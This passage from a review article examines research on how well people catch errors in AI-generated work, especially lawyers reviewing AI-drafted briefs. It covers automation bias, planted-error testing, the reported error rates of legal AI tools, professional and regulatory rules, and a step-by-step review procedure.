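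The larger experiment used only complaints for which two attorneys had judged the AI's summary ready to publish, so it did not test whether students could catch errors either. Students risked little by trusting the AI completely. Both attorneys had approved only 58 of 100 summaries. The students worked in early 2022, before ChatGPT, with a much more limited tool than current ones.

Newer AI tools have improved the quality of law students' work. An earlier trial, *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz), found that GPT-4 made students much faster but improved their work only slightly and inconsistently. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) tested two later tools: o1-preview, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, and Vincent AI, which retrieves legal sources and bases its answers on them. The trial included 127 students,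 according to Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance*.

Both tools significantly improved the quality of the work, and productivity rose by 50% to 130% in five of the six tasks. Vincent AI did not increase the number of hallucinations (false or invented statements produced by AI models). That result is encouraging for tools that draw on real sources, but it doesn't show how well the students reviewed the tool's output, which may have contained nothing invented for them to catch.

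### What made checking easier

The default-judgment experiment gives the most direct evidence of which parts of a review AI can speed up, because the same students used the same tool on seven different requirements. The assistant cut the time spent on four of them by 30% to 34%: the date of last payment, the debtor's address, the balance and the sworn declaration. A student working alone has to search many pages for each of these, but can confirm it quickly once she knows where it is.

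The saving was only 7% for proof that the debtor had agreed to the debt, which students could look for in a known place, and 18% for the chain of ownership, which students still had to reason through after finding the documents. Both savings could have been due to chance. The assistant seems to have helped most when an answer was much quicker to verify than to find.

Narrow questions probably also helped. The assistant answered one small question at a time, such as whether the complaint gave the date of the last payment, so a student could check each answer against one or two passages. Schwarcz also attributes the good results in the Minnesota trial to breaking the work into small pieces. In the 2026 meta-analysis, people and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task, though those experiments differed in other ways too. None of the law-student experiments gave one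 group narrow questions and another a broad one.

The published comparison also did not include an assistant that made the same recommendations without quotations, so the benefit of quoting sources remains an inference. Physicians in an earlier experiment accepted wrong advice more often when it came with a citation. The Los Angeles assistant displayed the quoted words beside its answer and linked them to the page, which makes checking easier. However, Worledge and colleagues do not report how often students opened those pages.

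State law and the court's procedures also set out what every filing had to contain, so the students could check for missing content as directly as for false statements. A lawyer reviewing a brief usually has no such list and would have to write one to check the brief in the same way.

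## Changes to the review task that alter how many errors reviewers catch

Small changes to a review form can alter how many errors people report. Beck, Eckman and colleagues tested this in *Bias in the Loop* (2025; published in the *Harvard Data Science Review* in 2026) with 2,784 American crowdworkers, people who do short paid tasks online. Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each beside a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from it, and decided whether the figure was correct.

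The researchers wrote the figures themselves, copying the kinds of mistake that language models had made on similar tables. They measured performance on the last seven figures, four of which were wrong. They randomly varied three things: whether participants who rejected a figure had to type the correct one, whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong, and whether the most accurate 10% would earn a £0.75 bonus on top of the basic £1.95. A week earlier, 1,230 of the participants had answered a survey about their attitudes to AI.

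| Difference between participants | Errors caught | Sound figures rejected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had to type a correction | Fewer | Fewer | 68%, against 66% without |
| Saw three wrong figures first | No meaningful change | Slightly more, possibly by chance | No meaningful change |
| Could earn a bonus | No meaningful change | Slightly more, possibly by chance | No meaningful change |
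| Were more sceptical of AI (not randomised) | More | More | Higher |

Requiring people to type a number made them accept more wrong figures and reject fewer sound ones, even though typing it takes only a few seconds. Accuracy rose by two percentage points, which over seven figures is about one extra right answer for every seven people. So the requirement must have prevented slightly more needless rejections than it caused missed errors. The gain disappeared when the researchers adjusted for differences between participants.

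For a brief, the requirement could still do more harm than good. Suppose it led 100 people to miss 20 more errors but make 34 fewer needless rejections. The harm would outweigh the benefit if a missed error were more than 1.7 times as bad as a needless rejection.

Correcting a brief takes far more work than typing a number, so a lawyer has a stronger reason to let a doubtful citation pass. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the figures and another correct them. A lawyer working alone could mark every doubtful statement before fixing any, but Beck and colleagues did not test either arrangement in their experiment.

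The kind of error mattered more than any of the three manipulations. Participants caught 82% of garbled numbers and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of figures that broke the rules on what counted as a valid answer, even though the rules appeared on every screen. Only 21% accepted a correct figure from BlackBerry's report, because recognising it as correct required knowing two ways of accounting for emissions from purchased electricity. Similarly, a lawyer will probably catch a wrong date more easily than a citation to a real case that doesn't support the point.

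### First impressions and scepticism

The radiologists who followed wrong mammogram categories had first seen ten correct ones, and it was unclear how much that good start contributed. Beck and colleagues included the missing comparison group and found that a good start made no difference. But the good start in their study was only three figures long, and someone who has used a drafting tool successfully for six months may have a much firmer opinion of it.

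Reviewers' attitudes to AI predicted their accuracy better than age, sex or ethnicity did. Those who were more sceptical of AI caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures.

The mix of figures favoured the sceptics, because four of the seven were wrong. Someone who rejected every figure would have scored 57%, and someone who accepted every figure 43%. If the tool had been right 95% of the time, the sceptics might have lost more by rejecting correct figures than they gained by catching wrong ones. The researchers also could not assign attitudes, so sceptics may have differed from other participants in other ways. In the experiment on editing abstracts, by contrast, people's trust in AI had little effect on how much of the text they changed.

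Once the researchers accounted for other differences, people who spent longer on the task also missed fewer errors but rejected more correct figures. They spent about as long on wrong figures (54 seconds) as on correct ones (55 seconds), so there is no sign that the errors made them hesitate.

### Bonuses, with and without feedback

A second experiment also found that bonuses had little effect on accuracy. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checked the factual accuracy of AI output and could earn a bonus equal to their hourly pay if at least 80% of their ratings were right. Their accuracy was 67.3% without the bonus and 68.9% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When people had AI help with the checking, accuracy was slightly lower with the bonus, but that difference could also be due to chance.

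In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) found a large improvement when they combined payment with feedback. They gave 450 people reasoning puzzles with tempting wrong answers and let them consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly. About half the participants earned $0.20 and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. The others got neither the payments nor the feedback.

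| When people consulted the chatbot | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected its wrong answers | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Followed its right answers | 87.6% | 92.2% |

Payment and feedback together raised the catch rate without making people reject correct advice more often. Sensitivity, the signal-detection measure of how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, rose from about 0.3 to 1.2. However, people still followed more than half of the wrong answers.

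Since everyone who received payments also received feedback, we can't tell from the experiment which one helped. Feedback is the more likely cause, because bonuses alone achieved little. But the payments also differed, as Shaw and Nave paid for every right answer, while Beck and colleagues paid only the top 10%, which a participant might reasonably have thought was out of reach.

Whether payment helps may also depend on the task. When people solved a puzzle without the chatbot, payment and feedback raised their accuracy from 42% to 64%, so they could do better by trying harder or learning from their mistakes. Beck and colleagues suspect that their participants were already doing their best on a difficult task, and payment wouldn't help someone who didn't know how to account for purchased electricity.

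Participants who received feedback saw the chatbot's errors but followed its correct answers more often. In contrast, the forecasters in Dietvorst's study, who could only keep or drop a model, tended to drop it after seeing it make errors. Lawyers could also learn from feedback, but they seldom receive it.

Another of Shaw and Nave's experiments tested a 30-second limit for each puzzle. Among people who used the chatbot repeatedly, the limit reduced accuracy from 80% to 71% when the chatbot was right and from 20% to 12% when it was wrong. Giving reviewers more time may help them judge both sound and faulty text, though checking a brief takes hours rather than seconds.

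### Making reviewers answer for their accuracy

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000) that, among students using an automated aid, those held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors than those who were not.

Accountability had less effect on professional pilots. Mosier and colleagues made some of their pilots accountable in the simulator and found no significant effect on performance. Pilots who *felt* accountable made fewer errors, but this may be because careful pilots feel more accountable.

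An experimenter's reminder that they are accountable may add little for pilots, who already answer for their flights, whereas students in a laboratory normally answer to nobody. A lawyer who signs briefs is more like the pilots, so telling her again that she is responsible probably won't change much. Accountability might help a junior colleague who checks the citations but isn't named on the brief.

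*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes another experiment with students, in which 52 participants tried to distinguish friends from enemies in a simulated combat task. Participants whose aid was right 60% of the time made more identification errors than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but not if they were held accountable. Accountability therefore seems to matter most when the aid is less reliable.

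In a cockpit simulator, a student who checks the gauge knows at once whether the aid is wrong, so extra checking shouldn't lead to needless rejections. Many statements in a legal brief can't be checked this way. An anxious lawyer may delete a sound argument because she can't quickly find support for it. Accountability would then increase both the share of errors caught and the number of needless rewrites.

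### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

A reviewer who has already formed a view can compare it with the AI's. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested this idea in *To Trust or to Think* by asking 199 people to look at pictures of meals, find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and choose a replacement that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately, and some of them were also warned when the AI was uncertain. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think first: answering before seeing the suggestion, with the option to revise afterward; waiting 30 seconds for it; or clicking a button if they wanted it. The table combines the three designs and covers only the choice of which ingredient to replace. The last row is an approximation calculated from the others.

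| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Designs that encouraged thinking first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 40% | 72% | 67% |

The designs more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong. But overall accuracy barely changed, because people also seem to have relied less on the AI when it was right. Participants also found these designs more complex, which could lead busy professionals to avoid them.

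The three designs, including deciding first, did not differ significantly from one another, so the result supports making people think before they accept an answer but doesn't show that deciding first is the best way to do it. In Everett's trial with clinicians, it made little difference whether the clinician or the AI gave an opinion first.

A lawyer reviewing a brief could decide first by listing the main arguments and controlling cases before opening the draft. This should help most with missing content, since her list might include a precedent that the draft leaves out. It won't help her detect an invented case, because she has no earlier opinion about whether it exists.

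### Explanations and evidence

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues (2020) tested whether an AI's explanations help people decide when to overrule it. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were favourable, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Some participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation. Each condition had about 100 participants.

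People were more accurate with the AI's help than without it, but explanations produced no measurable further improvement. For the beer reviews, accuracy was 89% with the confidence score alone and 88% when the AI also highlighted the words behind its answer. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explanations of the AI's preferred answer made people agree with it more often whether it was right or wrong, so they accepted more of its correct answers and caught fewer of its errors.

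One of the researchers wrote or selected some of the explanations by hand, but these were no more useful overall than the rest. For the logic questions, the handmade explanations included a plausible argument for each wrong option. A language model can also produce a fluent argument for a false proposition of law, and a lawyer who reads only the argument is unlikely to notice that the proposition is false.

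When people saw explanations for the AI's two most likely answers on items where it was unsure, and for only one answer where it was confident, they agreed with it less on the uncertain items. Overall accuracy did not improve, which may be partly because people also had to catch errors the AI had made with high confidence.

Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) offers a theory that fits these results. They argue that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer. Knowing which words influenced the AI, or following its reasoning, is not enough. They add that for most tasks no explanation makes verification easy, so improving explanations would not help much.

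Legal citations are partly an exception, because reviewers can look up a case to check whether it exists and can often tell from the relevant passage whether it supports the sentence. An explanation of why the draft cites the case doesn't establish either point. The default-judgment assistant displayed quotations from the file beside its answers, which is the kind of help that should work better under this theory.

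In *Human-AI Complementarity*, raters whose only help was search results and evidence were more accurate than unaided raters when no bonus was on offer. With a bonus, the improvement was no longer significant, so the benefit is uncertain.

Showing reviewers the cited passages could in principle help them catch more errors without needlessly rejecting correct statements, because a passage can confirm a statement as well as expose a false one. But this only works if reviewers read the passages, and some physicians seem to have treated the citation itself as proof.

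### Why rare errors are easier to miss

Most experiments on AI advice use advice with many more errors than a good drafting tool would make. In one experiment, four of the seven emissions figures were wrong, and in another, a quarter of the meal suggestions were wrong. Research on visual search suggests that people will miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare.

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005) that people missed a larger share of targets when targets were rarer. Participants searched cluttered pictures for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

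Professionals also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal work over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists later read the same images in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

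There are two main explanations for why people miss more targets when targets are rare. Someone who rarely finds anything may stop searching sooner. She may also require stronger evidence before reporting a problem, because most of the suspicious shapes she has seen were harmless. In a later series of experiments, *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues found that this stricter standard of evidence explained the effect. People could still distinguish pictures with a target from those without one equally well, but they said "no" more readily, so they also raised fewer false alarms.

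This is partly sensible, since the best criterion depends on how common errors are, but it is dangerous when a missed error, such as a weapon in a bag, does far more harm than a false alarm.

The effect of rarity may carry over fairly directly to faults visible on the page, such as a misspelled medicine. With an invented case, rarity would affect a lawyer earlier, when she decides whether to look the case up. After 200 genuine citations, the next search will seem like a waste of time. The cockpit experiments on steady reliability are consistent with this.

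Reviewers can miss most errors even when errors are common. In the simulated inbox, more than a fifth of the drafts contained a serious fault, and physicians missed most of these faults. If the visual-search results apply to text, physicians would miss an even larger share with a tool that makes such a mistake once in 200 replies. Researchers could test this by placing the same faulty paragraph in two sets of drafts, one with many other faults and one with almost none.

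### Planting errors to measure and sustain attention

Real threats are rare in airport baggage, so airports use a system called threat image projection, which inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. Whether the screener reports the threat or misses it, the software then shows that it was artificial. The airport learns how often each screener catches the planted threats, and screeners see more threats and get immediate feedback.

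The 2007 visual-search experiments suggest how this might sustain attention. Several attempts to make people more willing to report rare targets failed, but short retraining periods with common targets and feedback on each answer worked. Participants then remained more willing to report targets through periods when targets were rare and they received no feedback. Because retraining works by increasing this willingness, it should increase false alarms as well as catches.

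Planting fake citations in drafts would give lawyers feedback that ordinary filings don't, because a reviewer who missed one would learn of it the same day rather than later from a judge. It is uncertain whether this would work as well for briefs as for picture searches, since searching a picture takes seconds and checking a citation takes minutes. A lawyer who knows that a draft contains planted fakes might look up every case in it and then return to her old habits on the next brief.

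Tests with known answers are also used outside airports. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), which is about how AI developers review the work of their own AI systems, cites medical testing, where some samples have known results that are hidden from the testers. It proposes measuring the share of planted flaws that get past both automated monitors and human reviewers. A law firm could similarly measure the share of planted fake citations that get past both its citation software and its lawyers. If it tested only the lawyers, it would not learn which fakes the software would have caught.

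The planted errors also have to be realistic. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a test of AI reviewers, not human ones, with 100 errors planted in research papers. The first set of errors was so easy to find that the AI models caught nearly all of them. Making the errors harder required deleting text as well as inserting mistakes, for example removing the sentence that explained how the researchers calculated their main measure. A firm could likewise remove a controlling precedent from a draft to test whether reviewers notice missing content.

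*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out that testing reviewers with planted errors does not measure how well they detect the kinds of errors that nobody thought to plant. A reviewer might catch every planted citation to an invented case and still miss a citation to a real case that a higher court has overturned. To measure needless rejections as well, a firm would need to include passages it has already verified and count how many the reviewer changes.

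## What professional rules require and what evidence they lack

Lawyers' professional duties already assume the kind of evidence that a firm gathers by planting errors in its own drafts. The main American statement of those duties is Formal Opinion 512, which the American Bar Association (ABA) issued in 2024. As Williams explains, the opinion requires lawyers to have a reasonable understanding of a tool's "capabilities and limitations" and to verify its output. How much they must verify depends on the tool and the task, and a lawyer may check less if earlier testing gives her a "reasonable basis for relying on its results". *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) lists guidance from Texas, California, Michigan and North Carolina that also directs lawyers to understand generative AI's limits before using it for clients.

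Earlier testing is weaker evidence of a tool's reliability than it seems. Suppose a lawyer checks 20 citations from a new tool and finds them all sound. At 95% confidence, the tool could still get up to 14% of its citations wrong, or about four in a brief with thirty. She would need to check about 300 citations and find no errors to be equally confident that the rate was below 1%. Tools also change constantly, so last week's experience may not predict today's reliability, according to an article in the National Law Review. The ABA calls generative AI "a rapidly moving target". A firm could partly address this problem by repeating its test after each update, if the supplier discloses updates.

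### New York's certificate

The New York State Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026) added Part 161 to the state's court rules, effective 1 June 2026. The statewide policy is that lawyers and parties may use AI to prepare court papers and should not have to disclose it. The duty to review AI-assisted papers appears only in an attached model rule, which each court may adopt. Judges may also write their own rules or add none, according to NYSBA's *The New York State Unified Court System Has Adopted a New Rule* (2026), a notice on the state bar association's website.

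In courts that have adopted the model rule, anyone who uses AI to prepare a court document must "carefully review" it and independently check that none of the authorities or other material in it is invented. A lawyer's signature certifies that she has done this and that no invented material remains, and the court may sanction her if she fails to comply. People who represent themselves have the same duty.

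The certificate covers less than a careful review would. A brief that omits the controlling precedent can satisfy it, because nothing in the brief is fictitious. A brief that overstates what a real case decided arguably can too. Other duties, including competence, still apply to both faults, but a lawyer who uses the certificate as her checklist will mainly look for invented cases.

### Automation bias in the EU's AI Act

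Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires suppliers of "high-risk" AI systems to enable the people who oversee these systems to understand their capacities and limitations. Suppliers must also enable those people to remain aware of the tendency to rely on the output automatically, which the Act calls "automation bias".

The list of high-risk uses includes AI that helps a judicial authority research and interpret the facts and the law or apply the law to a case. It also includes AI used similarly in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration. The European Commission gives the example of a system that drafts decisions in small-claims cases. A judge checking such a draft is in much the same position as a lawyer checking an AI-drafted brief, but this part of the list does not cover the lawyer's drafting tool.

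Article 14 does not yet apply to the judge's tool either. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026. The law postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards were late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as those in courts, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

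Those products include medical devices, according to itcko's *EU AI Omnibus*, so physicians who use AI in such devices should eventually get similar help from suppliers. Software that only drafts replies to patients may not count as a medical device. The Dutch hospital that tested such software set its own rule that clinicians must review every draft before sending it.

In *Automation bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the Act's focus on suppliers does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. Experimental evidence supports them, since explaining the bias to Skitka's students prevented only some of their errors. *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?* (2026) warns that human oversight may remain largely a formality unless people have effective ways to scrutinise the AI's output.

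### How often, how badly and how detectably

Williams argues that lawyers' duties amount to appropriate reliance. Lawyers must understand a tool's limits, which is calibration. They must also match verification to the task, which Lee and See call functional specificity, and review drafts, which means deciding which output to accept. To do this well, they need to know how often the tool fails at the task, how much harm each kind of failure does, and how likely someone is to catch it in time.

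The frequency of errors in drafts can mislead a reviewer if she considers nothing else. Suppose a tool produces 10,000 citations, of which 100 are invented and 500 misstate what a real case decided. If reviewers catch 95% of the invented cases and 40% of the misstatements, 5 invented cases and 300 misstatements reach the courts. Misstatements go from five times as common as invented cases in the drafts to sixty times as common in the filed briefs. A firm that knew this would probably spend more time reading the cited cases, unless it thought an invented case did more than sixty times as much harm as a misstatement.

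Williams finds that existing studies of legal AI measure how often particular tools fail at one point in time, but not how severe the failures are or how easy they are to detect. The New York State Bar Association acknowledges that no independent studies or benchmarks are available, yet it tells lawyers to vet tools for "reliability, accuracy, and security". A playbook in one of its reports directs legal aid organisations to establish their own error rates, though these organisations have few resources to do this.

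Institutions have used checklists, training, written policies and certificates in place of this evidence. The New York courts' approval of AI tools for their own staff illustrates the problem. Approval means only that a tool is technically safe, not that it suits a given job, and a busy employee could easily confuse the two. Williams gives the example of *Withers*, in which the firm's policy required lawyers to verify AI output but did not specify how much verification the tool and task needed. This is a poor example because the lawyer verified no authorities at all, so a more precise policy would probably have made no difference.

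The missing measurements can be made, at least for narrow tasks. In the default-judgment experiment, Worledge and colleagues measured their assistant's error rate and the accuracy of the students who used it. But they tested one tool on seven questions, and a lawyer couldn't use their figures to decide how to check a brief.

### Error rates of legal AI tools

The most widely cited error rates are from 2024, and the tools have changed a lot since. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh and colleagues tested commercial legal research tools, including some whose makers had promised fewer hallucinations. The tools gave incorrect or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of queries. Williams also cites an earlier study of general-purpose models by Dahl and colleagues (2024). Two experiments from 2026 provide newer figures.

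| Test | Task | Faulty output |
|---|---|---|
| Dahl and colleagues (2024) | General-purpose models answered questions about case law | 58–82% wrong |
| *Hallucination-Free?* | Commercial tools answered legal research questions | 17–33% incorrect or unsupported |
| Salinas and colleagues (2026) | Two Google systems answered contract law questions | Professors flagged 3.5% as likely to mislead students or hinder learning |
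| Worledge and colleagues (2026) | An assistant answered narrow questions about a case file | 7.4% wrong |

The newer figures are much lower, but the tasks were different and probably easier. The Google systems could consult the course textbook, and the assistant only had to search one file. The table is therefore not a reliable measure of progress, and its rates can't be assumed to hold for a brief that draws on all of a state's case law.

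Williams describes a newer study of whether AI can check citations, in which Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) planted errors in legal briefs and ran AI detectors on them. The detector that found the most errors caught 83%, but it flagged more correct citations than incorrect ones. Detectors reliably found nonexistent cases and mismatched names, but not wrong page references or misrepresented content. Hallucination rates did not fall steadily from one generation of models to the next.

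A lawyer using such a detector would probably find that an even larger share of its flags were false, because real briefs should contain fewer errors than briefs with planted errors. Parasuraman and Riley's work suggests that she might then stop using it. The results also imply that software can already do much of the checking for invented cases, which leaves the lawyer with the slower job of reading the real ones.

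*Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), which tested leading models on citation checking, supports this division of labour. Its results suggest that reviewers may miss errors if they check only whether a case exists or accept the model's reasons without checking them. A tool that separates easy checks from difficult ones could still shorten the review.

### Whether a duty to check everything needs error rates

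A sceptic could reply to Williams that a lawyer doesn't need error rates, because she has to check every statement anyway, and a 3% error rate for citations wouldn't tell her which ones are wrong. When the New York courts' advisory committee on AI proposed a rule on AI in court papers, it similarly explained that existing duties effectively require lawyers to ensure the accuracy of "all statements made therein" (quoted in Mondaq's *The More Things Change the More They Stay the Same*). Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) also argues that AI creates no new obligation, since lawyers already verify junior colleagues' memos and experts' reports.

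This reply is mostly right for citations, because a lawyer can look up every citation in a brief whether the tool invents one case in ten or one in a thousand. She may also need to check her opponent's citations. *Is this Citation on Point?* describes *Noland v. Land of the Free*, in which a California appeals court declined to award sanctions payable to the opposing lawyers because they had not alerted it to the fabricated citations.

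A lawyer who checks every statement in an AI-drafted brief can still file it without its most important case, because that check does not cover precedents the draft omits. Williams cites a New York judge who considers the neglect of controlling appellate decisions a major problem in AI-generated filings.

The lawyer has to search the law herself to find a case the draft omits, and she needs some basis for deciding when to stop. If the tool omits a controlling precedent from one brief in a thousand, a short search may be enough. If it does so in one brief in ten, she should research the question almost as if she had no draft. Error rates would therefore help her decide how much to search, even though they would not show which case is missing.

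She could avoid needing the rate by always doing the full research. The New York City Bar Association similarly advises supplementing AI-generated research with human research. Full research would protect her from the tool's omissions about as well as her own research ever did. But the tool was supposed to save her that research, and it would now save her work only in the writing.

### The verification-value paradox

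Joshua Yuvaraj, a legal scholar at the University of Auckland, makes this cost the centre of a wider argument. Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, concludes that AI's net value to lawyers is often negligible. Above the Law's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii* quotes and summarises much of the reasoning, which runs roughly as follows:

1. A language model reproduces patterns in its training data and has no built-in connection to the facts, so any statement it makes may be false.
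2. Users can't see how it reached an answer, so they have little basis for trusting one statement over another.
3. Lawyers must stand by the accuracy of everything they produce, so they must verify all of the output.
4. The net value of AI is what it saves minus what verification costs.
5. As the savings grow, the cost of verification grows correspondingly.

The argument depends mostly on its weakest claim, that checking takes more time as AI saves more time. Yuvaraj (2025), in *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI*, calls the paradox a hypothesis and reasons that the more people trust AI, the more its mistakes harm clients and the more important verification becomes. This is a reason to check, but it doesn't make each check take longer. Reading a case takes the same time whether the tool wrote the draft in an hour or a minute. Checking time would rise with the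 time saved only if lawyers used faster tools to produce more text, or if better tools made errors that took longer to find.

Slaw objects that Yuvaraj has no timing data, though it also gives none for its own claim that editing is faster than writing. Above the Law gives the example of an AI system that does research that would normally take a lawyer 10 hours and cites 25 cases in its answer. The article suggests that confirming that each case exists and supports the point could take eight hours or more. At eight hours, the lawyer would spend about 19 minutes on each case and still save two hours. She would also have read many of those cases if she had done the research herself, so part of the eight hours is not extra work created by using AI.

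The time saved is clearer when checking an answer is faster than producing it. Law students reviewing default judgments worked faster with an assistant that quoted the file, and those in the Minnesota trial saved time on their first memo even though they were told to check the AI's output against the sources. Clinicians who used AI drafts for patient messages saved almost no time, probably because the replies were so short that they took little time to write anyway.

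Law Journal Newsletters (2026) divides tasks by importance, with little verification effort for low-stakes tasks and a lot for core legal work. *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024) suggests a better way to divide them, by how easily people can evaluate AI's performance. It found that this differs greatly between legal tasks, depending on how easy it is to identify a correct answer and whether the relevant information is available. High-stakes tasks are often hard to check, but not always. For example, the date of a last payment can decide whether a creditor may sue at all, and a reviewer can confirm it in seconds if the tool links to the right page.

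Yuvaraj's conclusion is most convincing for open-ended legal research. A lawyer commenting on Slaw's article points out that confirming an invented case does not exist can take a long time, and that reviewers have to check for what AI omits as much as for what it includes. To rule out omissions, a reviewer has to repeat much of the research. By contrast, a chronology of a client's emails draws on a fixed set of documents, and rereading them may still take less time than writing the chronology.

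Better evidence could also reduce the work of checking. As Williams notes, a lawyer who can't test a tool must either verify everything or accept significant risk. If independent tests showed that a tool almost never misquoted a source but often missed later decisions, she could spend less time comparing quotations and more time searching for those decisions.

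## A worked procedure for reviewing an AI-drafted brief

No experiment has tested a complete procedure for reviewing an AI-drafted brief. Research on separate parts of the review suggests a sensible order for the steps, though some steps have much better support than others.

| Step | What the reviewer does | Main fault it targets | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lists the issues, authorities and facts the brief needs before opening the draft | Missing content | Inference, with some support from experiments on thinking first |
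| 2 | Confirms that every source exists and every quotation matches | Invented cases and false quotations | Experiments with AI checkers, not with lawyers |
| 3 | Reads each cited passage or exhibit against the sentence it supports | Misdescribed holdings and facts | Experiments show that AI checkers miss many; that lawyers do better is inference |
| 4 | Judges the argument | Weak or overstated reasoning | Inference |
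| 5 | Rechecks every change | Errors introduced by corrections | Inference from court cases |
| Throughout | Marks doubtful statements first and fixes them later | Doubts she lets pass to avoid the work of fixing them | An experiment found that having to type corrections reduced catches; nobody has tested the remedy |
| Throughout | Records who did each check | Checks that everyone assumed someone else had done | Inference from court cases |

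### Listing what the brief needs

The lawyer starts with the other side's motion and the record, because reading the draft won't reveal a missing precedent. She writes down the issues the brief must address, the controlling authorities, the strongest authority against her client and the facts she must establish. She also searches for controlling cases herself, preferably without the tool that wrote the draft, which could easily miss the same case twice.

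She then compares her list with the draft. If the draft lacks something on the list, she adds it or decides the brief doesn't need it. If the draft cites a case she didn't list, the case may be useful or made up, so she checks it early.

She writes the list first because a draft with five tidy arguments can make it hard to think of a sixth. The law students who reviewed default judgments had a ready-made checklist, which Worledge and colleagues suggest may have improved accuracy by itself. The quality of a lawyer's own list depends on her knowledge of the field, so if the field is new to her, she needs to do some research first.

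### Checking the sources

For each citation, the reviewer confirms that the case exists, that its name matches the volume and page, that no later decision has overturned it, and that any quoted words appear in it. Software can do much of this. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) tested AI agents on briefs with planted errors. All but the weakest found more than 80% of the nonexistent cases and mismatched names. GPT-5 also found 95% of the quotations in which the researchers had replaced a word or two with synonyms.

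A person still has to check what the software flags. The test included 132 sound citations that did not turn up in CourtListener, a free database of court opinions. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of these as errors and GPT-5 flagged 25%. A lawyer should therefore look for a flagged case in a commercial database before deleting it.

Many citations are to real cases that don't support the point. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports this problem in 933 of the 2,203 matters then in Charlotin's database. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a public defender gives the example of asking a legal research tool whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity. The answer may sound reasonable but misstate the case it cites.

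AI checkers are less dependable here. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, models flagged 93–100% of citations to an unrelated case. When the case was right but the page was wrong, they flagged only 37–61% in court opinions and 52–83% in briefs. They tended to accept a page that covered the right topic even if it didn't support the proposition. *When Citations Mislead?* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) found that models were worse at detecting that an opinion didn't address a claim than that it contradicted one. Agreement between models isn't proof either, since in one of that paper's examples six language models all chose the same wrong holding.

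So the reviewer reads the passage herself. It probably helps to note in a few words what the court decided before she returns to the draft's sentence, so that the draft doesn't shape her reading.

She checks facts against the record in the same way. Charlotin's entry for *Future Field Solutions v. Van Norstrand*, a Maryland case from January 2026, lists one invented and four misrepresented exhibits or submissions, as well as an invented case.

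### Judging the argument and rechecking corrections

The reviewer judges the argument after checking its sources, because improving an argument is of little use if its main case doesn't support it. She asks whether each conclusion follows, whether the brief answers the strongest opposing point on her list, and whether it claims more than the passages she has read allow.

Any sentence that a person or a model rewrites should go through the source checks again. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a lawyer whose clerk had caught fabricated quotations in a first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reviewing it. The filed brief still contained seven invented or misrepresented quotations, and the judge fined him $1,000.

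For each citation, the record needs only one line naming who opened the source, the page they read and what they found. In *Withers* and *Leiske*, lawyers relied on colleagues who hadn't caught the errors. With a shared record, whoever signs the brief would see from a blank line that a check was missing. People should fill in the line while the source is open because memory is unreliable; the pilots, for example, remembered signs of fire that didn't exist.

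### How much effort each check deserves

A check is worth making when

*p* × *d* × *c* > *k*

where *p* is the probability of a fault, *d* is the added chance of catching it, *c* is how much more it costs to miss the fault than to fix it now, and *k* is the cost of the check. The costs and savings below are in minutes of a lawyer's time, and all the inputs are illustrative.

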